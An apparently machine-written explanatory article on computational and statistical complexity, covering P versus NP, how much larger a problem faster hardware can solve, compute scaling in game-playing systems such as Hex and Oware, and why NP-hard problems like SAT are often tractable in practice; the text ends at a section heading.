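# Computational complexity, statistical complexity and when computing power decides AI performance

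## Counting the steps and the examples a task needs

Computational complexity measures how the number of steps needed to solve a task grows with the size of the input. Statistical complexity, or sample complexity, measures how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, regardless of how much computation is available. Computer scientists and statisticians developed these ideas largely separately. Both matter in artificial intelligence, where a system usually learns a task from data and then has to perform it on a machine of limited speed.

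A task can need few examples but a very large number of computing steps. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of ten particular switches are up, but nobody knows which ten. Someone sets the switches at random sixty times and records whether the lamp lights each time. Almost certainly only one choice of ten switches fits all sixty results, so they are enough to identify the ten. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten switches from 100, and testing them one by one may mean going through most of them. Better search methods need fewer trials, but with so few results, every known method still slows down steeply as the panel grows. With only twenty results, about 16 million choices would fit, and no amount of computation could determine which was right.

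People running an AI system that performs poorly face the same uncertainty on a larger scale. The system may need more computation, or it may need more examples or a better method, in which case extra processors will help little. When does more computation improve an AI system?

### Running time and big-O notation

Here, a task is a general problem, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. An instance is one case of the task, such as finding that trip for the capitals of Europe. The instance size n is the length of the instance's description, though people usually count something more convenient, such as the cities on a tour or the squares along the side of a board. *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (Quanta Magazine, 2023) describes an algorithm as "a precisely specified list of instructions". An algorithm's running time is the number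 of elementary steps it takes on an instance of size n. By convention, this means the worst case, or the hardest instance of that size, even where typical instances are much easier.

One simple task is to decide whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³/6 sums. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, a post on their shared blog, the complexity theorists Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) mention a faster algorithm that takes O(n²) time. A standard version sorts the numbers, then for each one moves two markers inward from the ends of the list, looking for a pair that brings the sum to zero. Each of the n passes takes at most about n moves, so 10,000 numbers take roughly 100 million moves, compared with about 167 billion sums for trying every triple.

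In big-O notation, O(n²) means that, beyond some size, the number of steps stays below a fixed multiple of n². The notation keeps only the growth rate, dropping the multiple and any smaller terms because those depend on the machine and the programmer's skill.

A growth rate is polynomial if n is raised to a fixed power, as in n² or n³. In an exponential rate such as 2ⁿ, n is the exponent, so each additional item multiplies the work. *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, Port's commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, gives the example of a host choosing party guests who have views about one another, such as an aunt who will come only if a certain uncle stays at home. Each guest is either invited or not, so ten guests allow just over 1,000 combinations, and 266 allow more than there are atoms in the known universe.

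### P, NP, NP-hard and exponential time

Complexity theorists sort tasks into classes by how fast the number of steps grows with input size under the best possible algorithm, including algorithms not yet found. The classes below contain only yes-or-no questions. This restriction loses little, because someone who can answer "is there a tour under 500 km?" can narrow down the shortest length by repeating the question with other numbers.

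P is the class of questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. For example, navigation software routinely answers whether a road map contains a route between two addresses shorter than 50 km. Theorists treat "in P" as a stand-in for "practical", and *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) likewise takes efficient algorithms to be polynomial-time ones. This is only an approximation, since an algorithm with a running time of n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial but too slow to be practical.

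NP is the class of questions whose yes answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The usual example is Sudoku on grids of any size. Filling in a large grid may take very long, but checking a completed one is quick. Every question in P is also in NP, because a computer that can find the answer quickly can check it without a proof.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Planning the shortest delivery round is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, say there are tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, all convertible into one another. One of their examples is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, and nobody knows a method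 significantly faster than trying all the groups. Another NP-complete problem, listed by Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel*, is deciding whether a player of Super Mario Brothers can get from a given position to a given level.

For delivery rounds, it can also be much easier to check that a tour of a given length exists than to check that no shorter one does. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden on 18 March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. The tour was itself a short proof that this length was possible, since anyone could add up the distances. Researchers took another fourteen months to confirm that no shorter tour existed, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine. Nobody knows a general way to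 give a short proof that no shorter tour exists.

The still larger class called exponential time contains every question that some algorithm can answer in about 2ⁿ steps, or 2 raised to a fixed power of n. One such question is whether White has a forced win from a given chess position, when the board can be any size and no rule cuts long games short. A claimed win is hard even to check, because White needs a reply to everything Black might do. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this version of chess requires exponential time.

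### Which separations are proved

That last result rests on one of the few proven separations in the subject. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that giving a computer sufficiently more time always lets it solve problems it could not solve before. P is therefore strictly smaller than exponential time. Since NP lies between them, it must differ from P, from exponential time, or from both, but no one has proved which.

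Whether P equals NP remained open at the start of December 2026. In early October, OpenAI had released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) point out in *Open No More* that these were under a tenth of the problems its system had tried, and that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to a solution. Writing on 3 December, they advise readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

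Two later results are easy to mistake for an answer. One concerns 3-SAT, the party host's problem in standard form, with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that the new algorithm's running time has an exponent of O(n log log n / √log n), which grows a little more slowly than n. That is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it does not make large instances easy. If the constant hidden by the big-O were one and the logarithms were base 2, a million choices would still give an exponent of about 970,000. The algorithm also doesn't improve on the best known methods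 for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because rewriting a tour problem as 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

The other result, from November, concerns arithmetic on square tables of numbers. The determinant of an n-by-n table is the sum of all possible products of n entries, one from each row and column, with a minus sign on half of the products. The permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. A 20-by-20 table has 2.4 quintillion such products. The elimination method taught in linear algebra courses computes its determinant with a few thousand multiplications, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps. Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, which theorists write as VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*,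 call it the algebraic analogue of P versus NP. It leaves P versus NP itself open, since a program that only has to discover whether one affordable tour exists need not compute a sum over all tours.

P ≠ NP is therefore an assumption, though a well-supported one. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis failed, then raised it by a point after the VP ≠ VNP result. The evidence is mostly circumstantial. Fortnow and Gasarch point out that many people have looked for a fast algorithm without finding one, and that a single success would make every problem in NP fast to solve. They compiled their list in about 2024, alongside similar reasons for believing in other limits, and published it in November 2026 explicitly as a dated document. The failure of the exponential time hypothesis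 is a good reason to ask whether any claim that a task is beyond computers rests on a theorem or on a long run of failed attempts.

### Performing a task, finding a method and learning from examples

All these classes describe the computing resources a task needs when it is done by the best possible method. That method can be hard to find even when the task needs few resources. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Theorists had placed this task in NP by the mid-1970s. It had always been in P as well, but this was not known until 2002, when three researchers in Kanpur found an algorithm that proved it.

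Sometimes a long search for a faster method improves performance very little. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, the best algorithm without random choices exceeded linear time by a factor that stays below five for any network that could physically exist. Aaronson reports that in November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor, with the main ideas coming from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time, improved more. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, report that the exponent in its running time fell from about 2.371 in August to 2.25 in October, followed within weeks by a proof that arithmetic circuits can do no better. With an exponent of 2.25, multiplying tables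 with ten times as many rows and columns takes about 180 times as many steps, compared with 1,000 times as many for the schoolbook method. But the exponent describes only how the number of steps grows, and the constants that big-O notation hides may cancel the saving at any size an engineer meets.

Examples are a third resource, needed when nobody can write down a method for the task. The rules of chess fit on a page, so a program could in principle play perfectly without examples, but it would need an impossible amount of searching. Reading handwritten digits takes much less computation but many examples. A small neural network recognises a digit in well under a second, but no programmer has managed to state the rule it follows, and the standard collection for training such networks holds 60,000 labelled images. Training uses examples to guide a search for a method, so it requires both computation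 and data. This is one reason people confuse a shortage of one with a shortage of the other.

### Hardware, algorithms and data

Engineers measure AI computation in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a fractional part. A modern AI chip performs on the order of 10¹⁵ FLOP each second.

A developer uses training compute once, to build a model, and the model's operator uses inference compute each time someone runs it. A language model consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, processing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. During training, the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter for each token. Training a model with 100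 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 190 years on one chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so thirty billion answers use as much compute as the training did. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers produces more tokens and so uses more inference compute.

Computation is only one of the inputs that determine how well an AI system performs. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, an agenda for research on AI forecasting, lists hardware, software and training data, and considers how far hardware and software can substitute for each other. Many tasks seem to be achievable either with crude software on a lot of hardware or with good software on less. But the agenda also says that this trade-off may vary by type of problem or depend on the available training data, in which case there is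 no general rate of exchange. In practice, it matters which input is the binding constraint, meaning the one whose increase would improve performance now.

| | Computational complexity | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Steps, as the instance grows | Examples, for a given accuracy |
| What relieves a shortage | More or faster processors, more time, an algorithm with fewer steps | More examples, more informative examples, prior knowledge about the rule |
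| What does not | More examples, unless they make a quicker algorithm possible | Any amount of further computation on the same examples, if several rules fit them equally well |

Prior knowledge can reduce both the examples and the computation a task needs. Suppose an electrician mentions that the ten switches sit side by side on the panel. Then only 91 choices remain, a dozen lines of the record are almost always enough to identify the right one, and a person can find it by hand in an afternoon.

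## How much more a faster computer can solve

A faster machine can solve the same instance sooner or, as most people want, a larger instance in the same time. The textbook chapter *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* (ChalmersGU Data Structure Courses) describes someone who sorts 10,000 records during a lunch break, buys a machine ten times faster and hopes to sort 100,000 in the same time. That works if the sorting method's running time grows in proportion to n, the number of records. If it grows as n², the new machine can sort only about 32,000.

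### The largest solvable instance

Let B be the number of steps the machine can perform in the time available. A method that takes nᵏ steps on an instance of size n can handle any n up to the kth root of B. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle any n up to log₂ B, the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach B.

Multiplying the budget by 1,000 multiplies its kth root by the kth root of 1,000. The largest size therefore rises 1,000-fold at growth rate n, about 32-fold at n² and 10-fold at n³. At 2ⁿ the logarithm turns the multiplication into an addition. Since log₂ 1,000 is almost 10, the machine can handle about ten more units, whether it handled 40 before or 4,000. Starting from a budget of a trillion steps, the sizes are:

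| Growth rate | Largest size, 10¹² steps | Largest size, 10¹⁵ steps | Growth in size per 1% more computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1% |
| n² | 1 million | 32 million | 0.5% |
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.33% |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 49 | 0.036%, falling to 0.029% |

The last column gives the elasticity of solvable size, which is the percentage by which that size grows for each one per cent of extra computation. For nᵏ the elasticity is 1/k at every budget. For 2ⁿ, the largest solvable size is ln B / ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm. One per cent more computation adds about 0.01 / ln 2 to that size, a proportional gain of 0.01 / ln B. The elasticity is therefore 1/ln B, which shrinks as the budget grows. The base cancels out, so 3ⁿ has the same elasticity as 2ⁿ. Constant factors don't affect the proportional gain at polynomial rates either. A program that takes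 20n steps handles inputs half as large as one that takes 10n, but both can handle inputs ten times as large on a machine ten times faster.

In general, faster hardware helps less with harder classes of problem. On a machine 1,000 times faster, the 2ⁿ methods for the travelling salesman problem can guarantee the shortest tour through only about ten more cities in the same time. Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook on NP-completeness illustrates this pattern with tables, which the University of Victoria's *Understanding Time Complexity* reproduces. At a million steps a second, an n⁵ method needs 13 minutes for an instance of size 60, while a 2ⁿ method needs 366 centuries. On a machine 1,000 times faster, the 2ⁿ method would still need almost 37 years.

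The gain depends on a method's growth rate, though, not on whether it is classed as polynomial or exponential. A polynomial method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps has an elasticity of 0.01, lower than that of a method that takes 2ⁿ steps at any budget below about 10⁴³ steps. The calculation also covers only the worst case.

### What it means for hardware to matter most

Someone who argues that hardware matters most for a task may mean that the return to computation is high, so ten times more of it would bring a large gain. They may instead mean that computation accounts for most of the task's past progress, or that it is the main limit on progress now. These claims hold for different tasks, and the elasticity bears directly only on the return.

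A faster computer can sort a much longer list in the same time. Good sorting methods take a number of steps proportional to n log n for a list of n items, and in the textbook's example a machine ten times faster sorts a list 7.4 times as long. But a shop with 10,000 customers gains nothing from this, because an ordinary laptop already sorts its customer list in a fraction of a second and the shop has no longer list to sort.

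Suppose a courier firm's program takes about 2ⁿ steps to find a route through n stops that is guaranteed to be the shortest. The program can handle 40 stops overnight, but the firm needs 45. The firm has the addresses, the distances and a correct method, so it lacks only computation. Ten times as much computation would add only three stops, and the firm would need 32 times as much to add five.

Past progress depended on how fast computing power grew as well as on the return from each increase. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes half or more of all improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power, even though each extra unit had only a tiny effect. Computing power in these fields had grown by between 38% and 145% a year since 1990, which compounds to between 25-fold and almost 8,000-fold over a decade.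 In weather forecasting, for example, the return is low but still adds up. Halving the distance between the points of a forecast's grid in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points and usually requires twice as many time steps. Making the grid n times finer therefore takes roughly n⁴ times as much computation, so ten times more computation makes it only about 1.8 times finer. The paper's estimate also credits computing power with the changes in algorithms needed to use it, so a different accounting could give hardware a smaller share.

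Computing power explains much of the past progress in computer chess, but it no longer limits anyone who wants a program that can beat people. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. A faster phone would not win more often against humans, though it would still do better against another chess program.

### The Hex experiment

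In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board. The first to join their own two sides with an unbroken chain wins. Working out who can win from a given position is NP-hard on boards of arbitrary size, so by the argument above, extra hardware should help little.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much additional computing power improves play. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, an algorithm that teaches a neural network by having it play against itself. On each turn, the network suggests promising moves, a tree search looks ahead to improve on them, and the network trains on the results. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and ran about 700 million games between them.

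Jones used the games to give each snapshot an Elo rating. The difference between two ratings predicts the chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Jones set perfect play at zero by matching the best models against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

For each board, Jones plotted the highest Elo rating that any model reached with a given amount of training compute. The curve starts flat at the level of random play, climbs steadily, then flattens again at perfect play. During the climb, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board, which is enough to win about 95% of games against the weaker version.

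Perfect play took about seven times as much compute for each row added to the board. At that rate, a 9×9 board needs about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board, though even the 9×9 model took less than three hours on one graphics card. As with a 2ⁿ method, multiplying the compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of rows, so 1,000 times as much compute adds about three and a half.

The compute needed still rose much less steeply than it would in a search where it doubled with every added cell. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, and 17 doublings would have multiplied the compute by about 131,000. The increase may have been smaller partly because the models didn't have to solve the game fully. "Perfect" here means that the best models played about as well as MoHex in matches of 128 games, which does not require knowing the right move in every possible position.

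The exact figures also depend on how Jones rated the models. Rating them only by their games against one top player gave noisier results and a slope of 600 points instead of about 500. The fitted lines then imply nearly ten times more compute per added row. The overall pattern was the same, and it was regular enough that curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones. But even the larger boards were smaller than those people usually play Hex on, which are 11×11 or more.

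### Exponential costs and steady gains

A cost that multiplies by seven with every row seems hard to square with a steady 500 points for every tenfold increase. Jones's fitted line for the climb contains both:

Elo ≈ 510 × log₁₀(training compute) − 430 × (rows) − 4,400

Ten times as much compute adds 510 points, and adding a row to the board takes away 430. Making up for an extra row therefore takes 10 to the power 430/510, or about seven times as much compute. The compute needed to reach a fixed standard grows exponentially as the board gets larger, while on a board of fixed size each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

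In a contest, both players face the same board, so the 430 points per row come off both ratings and don't change the difference between them. As long as both players' ratings are still rising with compute, ten times more compute gives the same advantage on a 9×9 board as on a 6×6 board. The player with more compute will usually win, even when the task is far beyond both of them.

An Elo rating is also a logarithm. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) gives each player a strength γ, so that player A beats player B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), and the rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ. If the rating rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute, strength rises as a power of compute. The exponent is the number of points gained per tenfold increase divided by 400, which is about 1.3 for Hex. Fogelson and colleagues compare γ to a number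 of lottery tickets. A player with twice as many tickets as the opponent has a two-in-three chance of winning, however many tickets there are in total.

Jones noticed a similar pattern in Hex, where a player with twice the compute of its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Jones suggests that each model might in effect have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, but treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. Even in Hex the match is only approximate, since the measured slope implies a win rate nearer 70%.

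A small advantage matters more when only the overall winner gets anything. A player who wins 70% of single games wins about 92% of eleven-game matches. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes entirely to whichever AI model performs best on some measure, even if the runner-up is almost as good. A buyer of computation may therefore pay heavily for an improvement that looks trivial on that measure.

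Whether the returns appear to run out therefore depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two developers whose computation grows exponentially, one faster than the other. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the win rate against a fixed opponent, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero. On a smoothly growing measure without a ceiling, the gap shrinks to zero only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. The size of the largest instance that a 2ⁿ method can solve grows faster than that, as the logarithm of computation, so the gap keeps widening. If one developer's computation grows tenfold every year and the other's threefold, the first developer's lead in instance size grows by about 1.7 units a year.

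Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy too. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln s / ln p. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that slow gains in accuracy can hide fast growth in the length of task a model can finish. A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 138 steps at 99.5%. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but in their tests, where models had to keep a running total, accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones.

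### Other games

The 500-point gain does not carry over to other games. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after placing each one. In both games the rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until play was perfect or nearly so, but by only about 220 points per tenfold increase. The gains were almost equal even though a Connect Four player has at most seven possible moves and a Pentago player has up to 288, so a larger number of possible moves does not by itself reduce the gain from compute.

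Neumann and Gros could not explain why Hex gained so much more. They suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks may be responsible, since Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while they only made theirs wider. They also avoided tuning the training settings and warn that tuning could change their results. The gain from more computation therefore depends on both the game and the training method, whereas a complexity class describes only the game.

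Their results for Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, were worse. The rating rose by only about 150 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. At first they suspected the format in which the network received the board. Their later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), reported the same reversal in checkers and proposed another explanation. Both games remove pieces as they go on, so many games pass through the same few nearly empty boards, which make up an unusually large part of the training data. In Oware, larger networks became better at these easy endings and worse at openings, which matter more. Perfect play was not the limit, because Oware models trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Beyond a certain network size, the training method limited playing strength,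 and a larger computer would not have helped.

Straight-line gains also appear in single-player games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained models on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. To create contests, they gave two models the same levels and counted the higher score as a win. Ratings based on these wins were much easier to predict than average scores, and forecasts from small training runs stayed accurate for runs with up to 100 times more compute. However, in one range of Craftax compute budgets, the best model size fell as compute rose, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every game has a simple scaling law.

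| Game | Elo points per tenfold training compute | Win rate with ten times the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 95% |
| Starpilot (Zheng and colleagues) | 241 | 80% |
| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 224 | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 78% |
| Oware (Neumann and Gros) | 148 | 70% |

### Exchanging training for search

A game-playing system can also use computation during play, by searching further ahead before each move. On the 9×9 Hex board, Jones found that with ten times more training, a system could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the search. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position. Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily. Search had seemed to need much less computation, because it only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve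 play in all of them.

The best balance between training and search depends on how much the system will play. Suppose its owner spends ten times as much on training and cuts search to a fifteenth. This adds nine times the original training cost and saves fourteen fifteenths of the search cost. The owner saves money overall if search over the system's lifetime would otherwise have cost more than about ten times the original training.

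A larger network also takes more compute each time it evaluates a position. Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four models a fixed amount of compute per move, so models with larger networks had to search less. Playing strength rose with network size only up to a certain size, which was larger when the models had more compute per move.

### Larger problems outside games

Jones hoped that others would test whether results on small problems predict how much computation large ones need in other domains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, ran a similar test with logic puzzles. They gave a language model a list of facts and rules and asked which of four statements followed from them. They measured a puzzle's size by its depth, the number of successive deductions in the proof, and counted how many rounds of trial-and-error training the model needed to reach 90%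 accuracy.

The number of training rounds grew as a power of depth, which fitted the results better than an exponential. The exponent was 1.05 when the rules used only "if–then" statements, and 2.60 when they also used "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Ten times as many rounds therefore reaches puzzles about nine times as deep with the simplest rules, but only about 2.4 times as deep with the richest. The exponent also depended on the order of training. With rules that used "if–then" and "and", it was 2.36 when the model saw only puzzles of the target depth and 1.33 when the depth increased gradually. A round of deeper puzzles probably involves longer answers, so the FLOP required may grow faster than the number of rounds. The power law may also not hold beyond the limited range of depths tested.

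Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, directly estimated an elasticity for practical software work. They measured a task's length by how long it takes a person, and a model's ability by the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Across models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, one per cent more training compute went with tasks about 0.45% longer. At that rate, ten times more compute would make the tasks about 2.8 times as long, slightly less than the gain from an n² method.

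This estimate is rough, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the task lengths from scores on other tests, and the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. A more theoretical calculation by Fogelson and colleagues gives a far lower return on compute. They estimate that halving a language model's error rate takes about 90 times more training compute. By the formula for long tasks, halving the error at each step doubles the length of task a model can complete, so doubling the length would also take about 90 times more compute, compared with less than five times on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. One possible reason for the gap is that the theoretical figure counts errors on every word equally, while success at a task may depend on a few decisions on which models improve faster.

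Whitfill and colleagues also used their estimate to forecast what would happen if growth in computation slowed. In their main model, halving that growth halves the growth in task length. But the model assumes that better algorithms come only from more computation for experiments, so computation is the binding constraint by assumption. When they added human researchers as a second input, the predicted slowdown fell from 50% to about 45%.

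## Why some problems classed as hard are easy in practice

A problem's complexity class is a poor guide to whether a computer can solve the instances people have. Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of yes-or-no choices, even though satisfiability is NP-complete. Most theorists doubt that factoring is NP-hard, but nobody has publicly factored one of the 617-digit numbers that protect much of the web.

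### What a hardness proof covers

To prove a problem NP-hard, theorists typically show how to turn any 3-SAT instance into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. A fast method for the new problem would then solve 3-SAT quickly too. The proof for Super Mario Brothers, for example, builds levels whose passages act as logical conditions. Commercial levels are not built this way, and the proof does not limit how fast a program could check whether the levels people play can be completed.

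If P ≠ NP, no method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in time that stays polynomial as the input grows. A fast method may still exist for uses that don't need all of these guarantees. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists several ways to relax them, including accepting good performance on typical instances, near-best answers or a small risk of error.

### Satisfiability in industry and at random

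In satisfiability, or SAT, each choice is a variable. Each condition lists a few settings, at least one of which must hold, such as "the aunt comes, or the uncle stays away, or the cousin comes". Chip designers use SAT to check circuits. They give every wire a variable, write each gate as a few conditions and ask whether any input produces a wrong output. Gwern also mentions uses in computer security, theorem proving and planning, where instances can have millions of variables and conditions.

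A modern SAT program sets one variable, then fills in every value that setting forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds which earlier settings caused it, adds a condition forbidding that combination, and backs up. In practical problems, a few settings often force most of the others. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman reported in 2003 that in one delivery-planning problem with 6,783 variables, setting 12 well-chosen ones let simple deduction settle the rest. Those 12 variables have 4,096 possible combinations, compared with more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ for all 6,783.

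Random instances lack this structure. To make one, a program builds each condition from three randomly chosen variables and picks yes or no, with equal probability, as the right value for each variable. A condition fails only if all three variables have the wrong value, so it rules out one in eight of the possible assignments. With n variables and m conditions, the average number of solutions is therefore 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

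The difficulty depends on the ratio of conditions to variables. Simulations and calculations from statistical physics indicate that the share of large random instances with a solution drops from almost all to almost none as the ratio passes a critical value of about 4.27. The average number of solutions stays above one until the ratio reaches about 5.19, because a minority of instances have enormous numbers of solutions. With 100 variables and 427 conditions, the average is about 220,000, yet many instances have none.

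In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque measured how much searching such instances require. With 50 variables, the work peaked at a ratio of about 4.3 conditions per variable. When there are few conditions, a program soon finds one of the many solutions. When there are many, contradictions appear after only a few settings, so the program can abandon each wrong path early. Near the critical ratio, solutions are scarce, and a wrong setting may cause no contradiction until the program has set many more variables.

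Instances above the critical ratio are easier than those near it, but they are still hard. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio above the critical one, this kind of deduction takes exponentially many steps to prove a random instance unsolvable. A program that handles a circuit with a million variables may therefore fail on a random instance with a thousand.

### Approximate answers

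Travelling-salesman programs have found the shortest tours through as many as 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, Gwern reports that by 2007 they had found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, or about 47 km extra on a journey of 100,000 km.

Researchers can prove that a tour is close to the shortest possible length without knowing the shortest tour. They relax the rules, for example by letting a route use half of one road and half of another, which gives a problem that computers can solve quickly. The best relaxed route cannot be longer than the shortest real tour, so its length is a lower bound. The length of the shortest tour must lie between that bound and the length of the best tour found so far.

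Bounds like these also speed up exact search, because a program can discard any group of routes whose lower bound exceeds the length of a route it has already found. A courier firm limited to 40 stops by a 2ⁿ method could use Concorde, a program built on this idea. Concorde's worst-case running time is still exponential, but it usually finds the shortest route through 45 stops, and proves that it is the shortest, in under a second.

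Approximation works this well partly because, on a map, a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. If distances can be arbitrary, guaranteeing even a rough approximation is NP-hard. Suppose someone wants to know whether a tour exists that uses only the roads on a given list. They can assign length 1 to every listed road and length one billion to every other link. A method guaranteed to find a tour at most a thousand times as long as the shortest would then reveal whether a tour of listed roads exists, provided there are fewer than a million cities. Making the unlisted links longer extends the argument to any number of cities and any guaranteed factor.

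For 3-SAT, the exact limit on approximation is seven eighths of the conditions. Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies that fraction on average, and Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any higher fraction is NP-hard, even when all the conditions can hold at once.

Some problems are hard to solve even very roughly. An independent set is a group within a network in which no two members are linked, such as a group of people who are all strangers to one another. *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (Dhawan, Kızıldağ and Maitra, 2025) notes that, in a network of n members, finding the largest independent set to within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard in general for any fixed ε > 0. With ε = 0.1, the factor for a network of 10,000 people is about 4,000, so a method with that guarantee could return two people when a group of nearly 8,000 existed.

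The conversions that make all NP-complete problems equivalent preserve exact answers, but not necessarily approximate ones. For example, a nearly shortest tour of a set of cities may not convert into a nearly largest group of people who are all strangers to each other. Problems in the same class can therefore differ greatly in how well a fast method can approximate them.

### Random choices and special structure

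Random choices can protect a program against inputs that would otherwise slow it down. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one record, separating the smaller records from the larger ones, and repeating this on each part. If it always picks the first record, its worst case includes a list that is already in order, which takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 records. Picking at random takes about 160,000 on average, whatever the original order, so an opponent who knows the program can no longer prepare a list that slows it down.

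Random choices also let computers test for primes long before 2002, when a fast method without randomness appeared. In the Miller–Rabin test, a number that is not prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is below one in a trillion. Gwern points out that a few repetitions can make an error less likely than a hardware fault caused by a cosmic ray.

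For NP-hard problems, randomness usually shortens the running time but leaves it exponential. Uwe Schöning's 1999 method for 3-SAT starts with random settings of the n variables, picks a condition that fails and flips one of its three variables at random. It repeats this step up to 3n times before restarting with new random settings. If a solution exists, flipping at least one of the three variables would bring the settings closer to it. The method needs on the order of (4/3)ⁿ restarts, or about 3 trillion for 100 variables, compared with 10³⁰ possible combinations of settings.

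Special structure in a problem can eliminate the exponential running time. Suppose a host invites two families, and people quarrel only with members of the other family. The largest group without a quarrel is the largest independent set in a network with two sides, and a standard method for calculating flows through pipes finds it quickly. But as Dhawan and colleagues point out, the problem becomes NP-hard again if the group must include equal numbers from each family.

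### Chess and Go on boards of any size

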